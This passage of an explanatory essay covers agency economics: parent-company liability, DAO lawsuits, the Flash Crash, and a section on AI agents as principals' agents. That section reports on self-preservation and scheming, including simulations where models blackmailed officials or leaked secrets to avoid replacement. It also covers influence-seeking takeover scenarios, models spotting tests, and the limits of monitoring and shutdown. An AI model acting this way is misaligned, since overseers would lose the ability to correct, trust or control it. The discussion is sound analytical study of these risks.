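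The decision therefore gave parents more protection in the regions with broad tests and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using the emissions that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so that a parent's general troubles or a change in the use of one chemical would not distort the result.

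In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic emissions into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not change detectably, so higher production does not explain the increase in emissions. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts, as Shavell's argument predicts.

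Before 1998, plants in the regions with broad tests were already doing more to reduce pollution than the other plants, perhaps because liability there was stricter. The estimates also concern a narrow change in the law, since solvent subsidiaries still had to pay for their own clean-ups and other rules governed waste at plants that were still operating. The study is good evidence that protecting parent companies from liability leads to more pollution, but it doesn't show how much pollution limited liability causes overall.

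A later study of chemical companies found a larger difference. Each additional layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. The layers may not cause the higher emissions, because groups with dirtier businesses may add layers when they expect lawsuits.

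### The DAO

Companies get limited liability by registering with a government. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, may have no registration, directors or office. Its members pool money in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. These programs, called smart contracts, pay the money out under conditions written into their code. In a typical DAO, a member proposes a payment or a change to the code, members vote in proportion to the voting tokens they hold, and a program carries out the result.

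A program cannot be lazy or trade on its own account, as the East India Company's captains did. Members therefore have less to fear from whatever carries out their decisions, but they depend on the code being correct. Members of The DAO, an early organisation run by code, learned this in 2016. In April and May they bought tokens with about 12 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, then worth about 150 million dollars, and planned to vote on which projects to finance.

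A member who disagreed with the others could withdraw his share of the money into a new organisation of the same kind. The program sent the ether first and reduced the member's balance afterwards. On 17 June an attacker used a program that requested another payment each time it received one, before The DAO's program had updated the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth some 50 million dollars. The members could see the money leaving but could not vote quickly enough to stop it.

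The code made the attacker wait about four weeks before he could spend the ether. Ethereum's developers used that time to write a change to the ledger that moved the ether to a program from which The DAO's members could reclaim it. Some users objected that the attacker had only done what the code allowed, and that nobody should rewrite the ledger to suit the losers. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted the change on 20 July, but a minority kept the old ledger, which survives as Ethereum Classic. The members got their money back because people outside The DAO had the power to override its code and agreed to use it, though no rule obliged them to.

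### Suing Ooki DAO

From 2019 a company called bZeroX ran a program that let anyone with an Ethereum wallet bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders could vote to change the code, suspend trading and move users' funds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond regulators' reach.

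The CFTC settled with the company and its two founders in September 2022 and sued the DAO. It accused the DAO of offering illegal trades, acting as an unregistered broker and failing to check its customers' identities. As Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* explains, the CFTC described the DAO as an unincorporated association of the token holders who had voted.

Several organisations filed arguments in support of the DAO, but nobody appeared as the defendant. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the cryptocurrency firm Grayscale, who thought that anyone who defended the DAO would have established themselves as a member and might have become personally liable.

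In June 2023 Judge William Orrick ruled for the CFTC in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). He held that the DAO was a "person" under the statute, a term that includes associations. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, the maximum for three violations, banned further violations and ordered the DAO's website removed. Because nobody had contested the facts, he took the CFTC's account as true, so the order is weak evidence of how a court would decide a defended case.

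The judgment was against the DAO alone. The CFTC could try to collect from the DAO's treasury, but its power to collect from individual voters was less clear. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* points out that the judge had discussed membership when deciding whether the CFTC could deliver its legal papers to the DAO, and may not have meant to settle who was liable.

### Token holders as partners

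Users of the same trading program had already tried to make individuals pay for cryptocurrency lost in a phishing attack, in which a thief tricks someone into giving away access. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, they sued the DAO, its founders and others, alleging negligent security. They argued that the holders of the DAO's governance tokens were partners in a business.

Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they meant to be. In March 2023 a federal court in southern California refused to dismiss the whole of a negligence suit over a crypto hack at a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), because on the facts alleged the DAO's token holders could be partners. According to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*, this was apparently the first ruling to consider in substance what a DAO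 is under state law.

Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect the whole debt from any of them. If the users proved their case, a partner with a thousandth of the tokens could owe the full loss and would then have to seek contributions from the others, some of them anonymous. English investors were in roughly this position before 1855. One founder had said that the DAO would help the business avoid regulation, and Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* reports that the court appeared especially critical of this. It warned that courts will treat a business as a partnership if it is structured to try to get the benefits of commerce without the liabilities.

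*Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerned a much larger organisation. People who help verify Ethereum transactions earn rewards, but they must post a bond of at least 32 ether, which they can lose if they verify dishonestly or incorrectly. Lido pools ether from people who cannot or do not want to do this themselves. It pays them 90% of the rewards, pays 5% to those who do the verifying, and keeps 5%. According to the complaint, Lido managed more than $30 billion of ether at a time and had over 70 employees.

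Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued, arguing that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. One of its founders lived in Cyprus, another lived on a remote Australian territory, and nobody seemed to know where the third was. Samuels therefore also sued Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures, four investment firms that had bought tokens, claiming that they were partners in Lido.

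In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected a company called Dolphin's argument that Lido was only software and so could not be sued. He did so because Lido hired employees, and its token holders voted on decisions and kept a treasury. He also held that the plaintiff, Samuels, had alleged enough to treat Lido as a partnership, with Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly among the partners. If Samuels wins, he can collect from any of the three.

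Public statements about their involvement helped keep three of the firms in the case. Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in Lido's governance, Dragonfly had said it looked forward to being more active, and a post on Lido's website credited Paradigm with writing code. The complaint contained little about what Robot Ventures had done, and the judge dismissed the claim against it. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had to assume the allegations were true. Evidence might later show that the partnership consisted of the founders alone, or of everyone who held a token. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) nevertheless describes the order as a possible new worry for venture capital firms that support such projects.

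### Wyoming's alternative

Wyoming has passed two laws that let the members of a DAO avoid this exposure. Since 2021, a DAO has been able to register there as a limited liability company. It must keep an agent in the state to receive legal papers from anyone who sues it. A second law, in force since July 2024, created the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, for groups of at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. Such an association may run a business but may not distribute the profits as dividends.

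Under the 2024 law, the association is a legal person separate from its members. It can own property, sign contracts and defend itself in court. Members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it or vote, but they remain liable for wrongs they commit themselves. Someone could therefore have appeared in court for such an association without the risk that apparently deterred Ooki DAO's members.

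The protection also brings back the judgment-proof problem. The law does not require the association to hold a minimum sum or carry insurance, so a victim can collect only what is in the treasury, which may be very little even if the DAO handles billions of dollars of other people's money.

### Participants without a controller

In all three cases, the judges refused to accept that an unregistered DAO's lack of a controller left nobody to sue. They treated the participants as an association or a partnership, but the cases differed on who belonged to it. The CFTC's definition in the Ooki case covered token holders who had voted, and the *Sarcuni* ruling could reach holders of governance tokens generally. Samuels's theory covered only those with enough tokens to take a meaningful part in running the business.

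Shavell's condition for extending liability favours the narrowest of these. Liability for another's conduct reduces risk only if the person held liable has assets at stake and can influence that conduct. Samuels held 132 of a billion tokens, and having to pay for everything Lido did would have ruined him without making Lido any safer. Paradigm, by contrast, had bought 100 million tokens and, according to the complaint, checked some of the code.

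But if participation creates liability, token holders can protect themselves by not voting, and investors can protect themselves by saying little about what they do. A shareholder in a registered company can vote against the directors, propose new ones and criticise the accounts without risking more than the price of the shares.

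## Whether the economics of agency applies to AI systems

Bonds, lawsuits and pay in shares work on people because they want money and fear losing it. The dispute over whether the same economics applies to AI systems began with *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019). It described how people might gradually lose control to systems that pursue measurable goals.

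Training tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it works best when someone can measure success quickly. A program can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether he should, because nobody can easily score the answer. Christiano expected companies, police forces and legislatures to rely more and more on systems that improve a measured result, such as the number of reported crimes. The measure would drift away from what people wanted. People would notice and correct this for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated for them, though they might still be growing richer.

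Christiano added a worse possibility, that some programs might seek influence whatever their other goals. Training would not weed them out, because people use the programs that score well, which gives a program that seeks influence a reason to score well. He did not claim to know how often training would produce such programs. If they became common, they would make themselves useful until a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, left people unable to recover from many of them failing at once. *What failure looks like* concedes that the early stages would resemble corporate lobbying or the principal-agent problems of human institutions.

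The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the scenario was an agency problem, and that the large literature on such problems gave no reason to expect ruin. Hanson thought it plausible that both the agents' rents and the principal's losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when, for example, results are noisy or agents can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents make them worse. Most of their models assume agents who reason perfectly, and still produce modest losses. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable ones.

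The worked example in the first section can illustrate his argument. Suppose a more capable agent has a 5/6 chance of the 2,000 yield with effort and a 1/2 chance without it, up from 2/3 and 1/3. Effort still adds 1/3 to the chance, so the bonus stays at 300. On average, the agent now collects 250 and keeps 150 after the cost of its effort, up from 100, while the principal keeps 1,500, up from 1,300.

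Stuart Armstrong (2019) replied to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at the age of ten, and his main administrator removed him after 36 days. Economists mostly study agents where institutions punish gross abuse. Armstrong argued that Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions or rivals that could restrain powerful AI systems in the same way.

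Readers of his post pointed out that a list of deposed child rulers proves little unless we also know how often adult rulers are deposed. If advisers depose both equally often, the gap in ability may not matter. One reader also noted that Hanson's evidence relies on models in which everyone reasons perfectly. Such models cannot show what happens when one party is much cleverer than the other, so economists may have found no effect of intelligence because they never looked for one.

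### What the models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, checked what economists had modelled. They also asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high rents. He said it did not, because AI systems earning ordinary rents would still become collectively rich, and people would then share the world with a powerful competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

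On this account, the main loss comes later and outside the relationship that agency models describe. If an employee saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, economists would not count the employer's loss as a rent. Agency models can help estimate how much AI agents might accumulate, but they cannot predict what the agents would do with it.

An AI agent may not be able to accumulate anything. Some systems shut down after each task and cannot carry a gain forward, and the owners of others may take whatever they earn. Competition could also keep rents low, since copying a program is much easier than training another skilled worker. But whoever performs complex tasks that are hard to monitor usually earns larger rents.

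Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, in which a very capable system achieves its goal in a way nobody foresaw. In an example they took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine told to reverse ocean acidification develops a catalyst that does so, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Almost every agency model assumes that the principal knows all the actions open to the agent. Without that assumption, the worked example has a very different result. Suppose the more capable agent discovers a shortcut that guarantees a yield of 2,000 without effort but does 5,000 of damage to the principal's other property. The agent takes the shortcut because it then keeps the full bonus of 300 instead of 150 on average. The principal loses 3,300 (2,000 − 300 − 5,000) instead of keeping the 1,500 it expected. The agent gains only 150 from a change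 that costs the principal 4,800, so a small rent for the agent does not imply a small loss for the principal.

This result follows directly from the assumption that the principal has overlooked the shortcut. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that this may be why economists pay such cases little attention, and that the lack of research should not be taken to mean the cases cannot happen. The main uncertainty is whether designers will overlook a disastrous option. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks designers can easily rule out harmful actions by adding simple terms to the system's objective. An agency model cannot settle whether he is right, because the modeller has to assume the answer.

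Models in which the principal is less capable than the agent are also rare. After a long search and asking several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Economists more often study the opposite case, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano considers the most likely danger to be a world in which very few people understand the most important fields, a case on which the economic literature has little to offer.

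Carlier and Davidson replied to Armstrong's point about institutions by arguing that people would promptly stop using AI systems if they could not enforce agreements with those systems. This reply is weaker than the rest of their review because it assumes that users discover the problem in time and that those who profit from a system also bear the harm. They themselves suspected that a principal under competitive pressure might accept a serious risk that fell mostly on others, much as a judgment-proof firm does.

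Their review leaves Hanson without good evidence that a disaster is unlikely, but it gives Christiano no evidence that one is likely. Hanson also argued that it was too early to work on the problem because nobody knew what powerful AI would look like. That argument is weaker now that companies sell AI agents and researchers can experiment on them.

### AI agents as self-interested employees

Rauba and colleagues want developers to treat every system in which one AI agent delegates to others as a principal-agent problem. They base this on conflicting goals and on the hidden information described in the first section, which comes from limited context windows, opaque calculations and unreliable explanations. More reading time would not fully solve the problem of hidden information. An orchestrator could read its sub-agents' material in batches, but language models tend to lose information in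 long texts. Researchers have also proposed models that do part of their reasoning in numbers instead of words, which would leave no text to check for that part.

Their evidence of conflicting goals comes from tests for scheming, which means secretly pursuing an aim the principal does not share. They cite simulations by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In at least some cases in these simulations, models from every developer tested blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

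Rauba and colleagues sort such behaviour into the two standard categories. An AI agent that secretly works against its principal during a task is a case of hidden action. A model that behaves well only until people trust it is a case of adverse selection, like a used car with a defect that only the seller knows about. They admit that the line between the two is less clear than in economics, because it is uncertain what would count as a contract with a language model. They suggest treating a model's public release as the start of the contract.

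They then turn to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for people who have private information. In their notation, what agent *i* gains is

v = u(x, θ) + m,

where x is the outcome that the rules produce, θ is the agent's private information or type, u is the value the agent places on that outcome, and m is a payment or penalty. A designer can restrict the outcomes or change the payments. Among the mechanisms that Rauba and colleagues propose for study are audits that start when something looks abnormal, reputation systems, scores like those that banks give borrowers, internal prediction markets and tournaments. They do not test any of them.

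Some of these mechanisms would work even if AI agents had no interest in a reward. An orchestrator that gives the same job to five sub-agents and uses the best result gets the benefit of a tournament whether or not any of them wants to win. A reputation score can help a user choose a reliable agent even if it doesn't motivate the agent to be reliable. A prediction market, by contrast, needs participants who want to make money or some substitute for it.

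Training a language model to optimise an objective does not show that it calculates in its own interest. Rauba and colleagues argue that such training often makes self-interested calculation more natural to assume in language models than in people, but training selects programs that score well, and programs with quite different aims can get the same score. Christiano's argument depends on this fact. Only experiments can show whether a particular agent has stable aims that a payment could serve.

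### Whether pay and punishment work on software

In *Governing AI Agents*, a law journal article, Kolt (2026) doubts that the payment term has much meaning for AI agents. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Shares, fines, prison and disgrace influence people who value money, freedom or a good name. Developers could make a program value its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver has observed that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. A program that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

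Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem. Incentives address motives, such as a chief executive's desire to enrich himself at the shareholders' expense. But a customer-service program that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks competence, which no bonus would correct.

An early experiment gives each side some support. Phelps and Ranson (2023), whose abstract appears in a comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, gave a simple online shopping task to AI agents built on two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. Both sometimes put other aims ahead of the principal's, as Rauba and colleagues would expect. But when the experimenters changed who knew what, GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more than GPT-4, which kept more rigidly to its existing dispositions. If AI agents calculated their advantage the way agents in economic models do,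 one might expect the more capable GPT-4 to adjust more. Two models from 2023 are weak evidence about current ones.

The Anthropic simulations suggest that consequences can influence software, since some models changed their behaviour in response to the prospect of being replaced. But they resorted to blackmail instead of working harder, which is the danger that Oliver and Kolt describe. Researchers had set up the conflict, so the results do not show how often it would arise in ordinary use.

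Companies that cannot pay AI agents for performance lose less than one might think, given Holmström's doubts about strong incentives inside firms. The people behind an AI agent also still respond to money. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", such as a developer or an advertiser whose interests an AI agent serves without its user knowing. An agent that books hotels, for example, might favour hotels that pay its developer. Ordinary agency economics fits this case well because the party with the conflicting interest is a company.

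A fine on the developer can therefore change how an AI agent behaves even if the agent doesn't care about fines, because the developer can retrain it. As with parent companies, this works only if the developer has assets to lose and enough control over what the agent does. A fine on an entity run entirely by AI agents would not have this effect unless the agents cared what happened to the entity.

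### What training, screening and monitoring can do

A contract changes what an agent gains by acting on its preferences, but not the preferences themselves. A developer has other ways to influence an AI agent's behavior, most of which would work even if the agent had no preferences.

| Tool | Must the AI agent care about the consequences? | What the tool depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus or fine for the agent | Yes | A correct measure of the result |
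| Training | No | A score that reflects what the principal wants |
| Screening before use | No | Similar behaviour in tests and in use |
| Monitoring | No | Someone who can understand the records in time |
| Limits on tools and access | No | Limits that the agent cannot get around |
| Shutdown | Only if the threat is meant to deter | Someone with the power and the will to use it |

Training changes the agent itself, which employers can do only slightly. The "reward" in training is a score that guides changes to the program, not a payment to the agent, so training does not need a self-interested agent. The measurement problem remains, because if graders give high scores to reports that look complete, training will strengthen whatever produces such reports, including a tendency to invent findings. Rauba and colleagues also argue that adjusting the rewards has not prevented models from developing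 goals of self-preservation. Moreover, most principals do not train the agents they use. Phelps and Ranson's argument implies that a business buying access to a finished model is more like an employer hiring an adult than a parent raising a child.

Screening helps only if unsuitable agents fail more often than suitable ones. Suppose one candidate model in ten would misbehave in use, and 99% of the good models pass a test. If 90% of the bad ones also pass, a model that passes still has about a 9% chance of being bad. If only 20% of the bad ones pass, the chance falls to about 2%. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test with little effect on its other aims. Rauba and colleagues cite evidence that models try to tell the difference.

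Developers can nevertheless test software in ways that no employer could test an applicant. They can run the same model through a situation many times, changing one detail each time. Kolt mentions a study in which researchers built deceptive AI agents to find out whether safety measures would work on them.

AI agents are also easier to monitor than people in some respects. They can record all their actions automatically, and developers know how they built the system and can often read its intermediate reasoning. The East India Company's directors had nothing comparable. But an agent may produce thousands of words for each action, faster than anyone can read them. Other AI agents can read them, but they may make the same mistakes, and people who trust them may stop checking. Kolt adds that monitoring only identifies a problem. To prevent one, someone must approve important actions before the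 agent takes them, as Fama and Jensen recommended for companies.

Restricting what an agent may do suits software better than paying the agent does. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* quotes a common-law definition in which the agent acts "subject to the principal's right of control". Kolt explains that the common law of agency also generally bars human agents from appointing sub-agents unless the principal consents or an emergency makes it impossible to ask. A developer can write a similar rule into an orchestrator's permissions. Economists study such restrictions in models of optimal delegation, which don't require wages, but Carlier and Davidson point out that these models assume the restrictions will hold.

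Shutting down an AI agent resembles dismissing an employee. Dismissal withdraws the employee's authority and stops their work, but *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats these as separate powers for an AI agent. A customer may be able to withdraw the agent's authority to act for it while only the vendor can stop the program from running. If the customer and vendor disagree, or the vendor responds slowly, the agent may keep acting without authority. Shutdown may also be too expensive when a business depends on the agent.

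### Companies and superintelligences

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* rejects two conclusions that some people draw from describing companies as superintelligences, meaning systems far more capable than any human. One is that society can live with superintelligent AI, and the other is that companies are the real danger.

A company outperforms individuals mainly on work that many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had entered a tournament for the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov beat a crowd of opponents, called "the World", at chess. Arbital suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, since employees can often see a better plan than the one their company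 follows. A company also cannot think faster than the people in it.

The people who make up a company also restrain it. An executive may refuse to commit a crime that would benefit the company, because she would go to prison and the shareholders would collect most of the gain. Employees can disobey, leak documents or resign. A company whose plans would kill everyone would need help from people who would die too. Companies also face governments and rival companies whose members think as fast and as well as their own. An AI system, by contrast, might work much faster than people, improve its own design and run many copies of itself that cooperated perfectly. For these reasons, Arbital argues that experience with companies does not show that superintelligent AI would be harmless.

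This criticism applies most directly to a single, hypothetical system with one goal. A team of present-day AI agents is more like a company, because its members are separate programs that lose information when they pass messages to one another. But the team may lack a company's internal resistance to harmful instructions. If the same model runs every sub-agent, a harmful instruction that one accepts will probably be accepted by the others too. A developer could restore some of that resistance by using different models and by giving each agent a way to alert a person outside the team.

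### Where the two sides expect different results

Several of these disagreements lead to predictions that researchers could test:

- **More capable agents.** Give a weaker and a stronger model the same task under the same supervision. Hanson's argument implies that losses will grow no faster than the value of the work. Christiano's implies that measured results will improve faster than the results people actually want.
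- **Supervision.** Tell some AI agents that a supervisor will read their records and others that nobody will. If Rauba and colleagues are right about motives, the unsupervised agents will conceal more. If incompetence causes most failures, both groups will make about the same number of mistakes.
- **Rewards.** Offer agents more computing time for accurate reports. A principal-agent model predicts greater accuracy if they value the computing time. Kolt's argument predicts little change in agents that do not value it, and new conflicts of interest in those that do.
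- **Tests before release.** Compare how models behave in tests with how they behave in use. Christiano's argument implies that the difference could grow as models become better at recognising tests. If training usually produces the intended goals, it should stay small.
- **Competition.** Let users choose among agents from several suppliers. Standard agency models predict smaller rents. Christiano's argument predicts that agents which merely seem trustworthy will also win customers, so lower rents need not mean better behaviour.
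- **Larger teams.** Add agents to a task that cannot be divided. If the team works like a company, it will perform little better than its best member. A clear and repeated improvement would count against the comparison.

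## Markets of trading and pricing programs

A board can dismiss a chief executive and an orchestrator can discard a sub-agent's work, but nobody has that authority over all the programs that trade in a market. Together, the programs may therefore do harm even when each one follows its owner's instructions. This is roughly what happened on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

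### The Flash Crash

Staff of the CFTC and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, took almost five months to reconstruct that afternoon. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes investors who were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

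At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the regulators' summary, quotes a *New York Times* article in which officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. Barclays had supplied the program, but Waddell & Reed set it to sell contracts at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the firm had used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and its first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

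The 9% setting makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. But high-frequency traders can raise the volume without any increase in demand, because their programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much at any time. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the fund's program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new buyer has arrived.

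Something similar happened from 2:41. The fast traders had built up about 3,300 contracts and began to sell. Over the next few minutes they reduced their holdings by about 2,000 contracts but traded nearly 140,000 to do it, a third of the total volume. The fund's program reacted to the volume by selling faster, and the price of the E-Mini fell by 3% in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, fast traders traded another 27,000 contracts and ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

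At 2:45:28 the computers of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Many investors leave orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the exchange's system pauses the market when a chain of these orders would move the price by more than six index points. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction. Duffy (2010), the exchange's chairman, told a Senate committee that the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause.

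The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept running after the pause, until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 as the price recovered. Its settings had not changed, but it did little damage once there were enough buyers. FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders remained much lower than before.

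The fall had spread to the stock market because some traders bought cheap E-Minis and sold the corresponding shares. Separate pauses by individual firms then made it worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had set their programs to stop after a sharp price move so that a person could check what was happening. Some of these people feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and many withdrew from trading. The futures exchange had stopped buyers and sellers at once, but when these firms paused to protect themselves, the buyers left and the sellers' orders stayed in the market.

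Orders to sell at any price now met stub quotes, placeholder offers far from the normal price that firms posted to satisfy a duty to quote a price at all times. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By 3:00 most prices had recovered. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, but they let sales at half price stand.

### The dispute over causes

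Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade. They classified accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, then checked whether that behaviour changed on 6 May. They found that the fast traders traded in the same pattern as prices fell. An inspector who had tested these programs on an ordinary day would therefore have seen much the same behaviour and had no reason to expect a crash.

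The fast traders were also too small to absorb the sale. Together with slower firms in the same business, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. No rule required them to keep buying. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders had contributed to the crash by trading ahead of slower participants, but had not caused it.

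Others doubt the regulators' emphasis on the fund. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would execute immediately, so it could not have pushed the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its orders were of that kind. The regulators' figures also suggest that the sale mattered. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Without the 35,000 that the fund sold, long-term sellers would have sold slightly less than long-term buyers bought, though other traders would presumably have behaved differently.

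Almost five years later, police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, who had traded E-Minis on his own account. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Navinder Sarao pleads guilty to spoofing and wire fraud* (2016), he admitted to earning $12.8 million from fraud over five years. The CFTC said that his conduct, together with other events, "directly contributed" to the crash. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government find other offenders.

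Because Sarao pleaded guilty, no trial tested how much his orders contributed to the crash on 6 May. His fraud continued for years without another crash of this kind, and Waddell & Reed had previously made a very large sale without causing one. The evidence best supports the view of CFTC commissioner Chilton, who wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

### Controls introduced after the crash

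The stock market already had circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a large price move, but they applied only to a fall in the whole market. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes regulators' finding that none of them stopped trading on 6 May. Later that month the SEC told Congress that it was preparing pauses for individual shares. PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the first version, which halted trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The SEC also approved rules banning stub quotes, and then added or tightened several other controls.

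| Control | Who applies it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands, from 2013 | Exchanges | Block trades too far from a share's average price over the last five minutes, usually 5% for large companies. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. |
| Market-wide circuit breakers, tightened in 2013 | Exchanges | Stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. |
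| Pre-trade checks, from 2011 | Brokers | Reject orders that look like errors or exceed a customer's credit limit before they reach an exchange. |
| Consolidated audit trail, from 2020 | Exchanges and brokers | Report every order, change, cancellation and trade in shares and share options to a common database. |

Pre-trade checks apply to single programs, and their effectiveness depends on how well each firm designs them. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital failed to install new code on one of its servers. In about 45 minutes that server sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate checks. Even perfect checks might not have stopped the sale on 6 May 2010, because Waddell & Reed intended the sale and owned enough shares to justify it.

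Price bands prevent trades at a penny, but many halts at once can cause new problems. On 24 August 2015 the bands stopped trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders value such a fund using the prices of the shares it holds, so halts in those shares made the funds harder to price. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading.

The market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. On two of those days the S&P 500 still closed more than 9% down. A pause can help when buyers need time to arrive, as in 2010, but investors with a good reason to sell will still have it when trading resumes.

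A badly designed trading halt can speed up a fall in prices. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The two limits were so close that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry before the second. On 7 January the market reached the 7% limit within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days.

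The audit trail helps regulators find causes afterwards. It does not cover futures such as the E-Mini, so it would have recorded the crash in shares but not the futures sale that preceded it.

### How pricing programs keep prices high

Programs also set the prices of ordinary goods. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found such programs widespread on Amazon's marketplace, where they compete largely with one another. Here the programs' owners may be pleased with the result, at the buyers' expense.

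Suppose two petrol stations each earn 100 a day if both charge a high price and 60 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns 150 that day. If the rival then charges the low price for two days before returning to the high one, the station that cut its price gains 50 on the first day but loses 40 on each of the next two, leaving it 30 worse off than if it had kept its price high. Managers who agreed on such a scheme would break the law, but pricing programs may arrive at it separately by trial and error.

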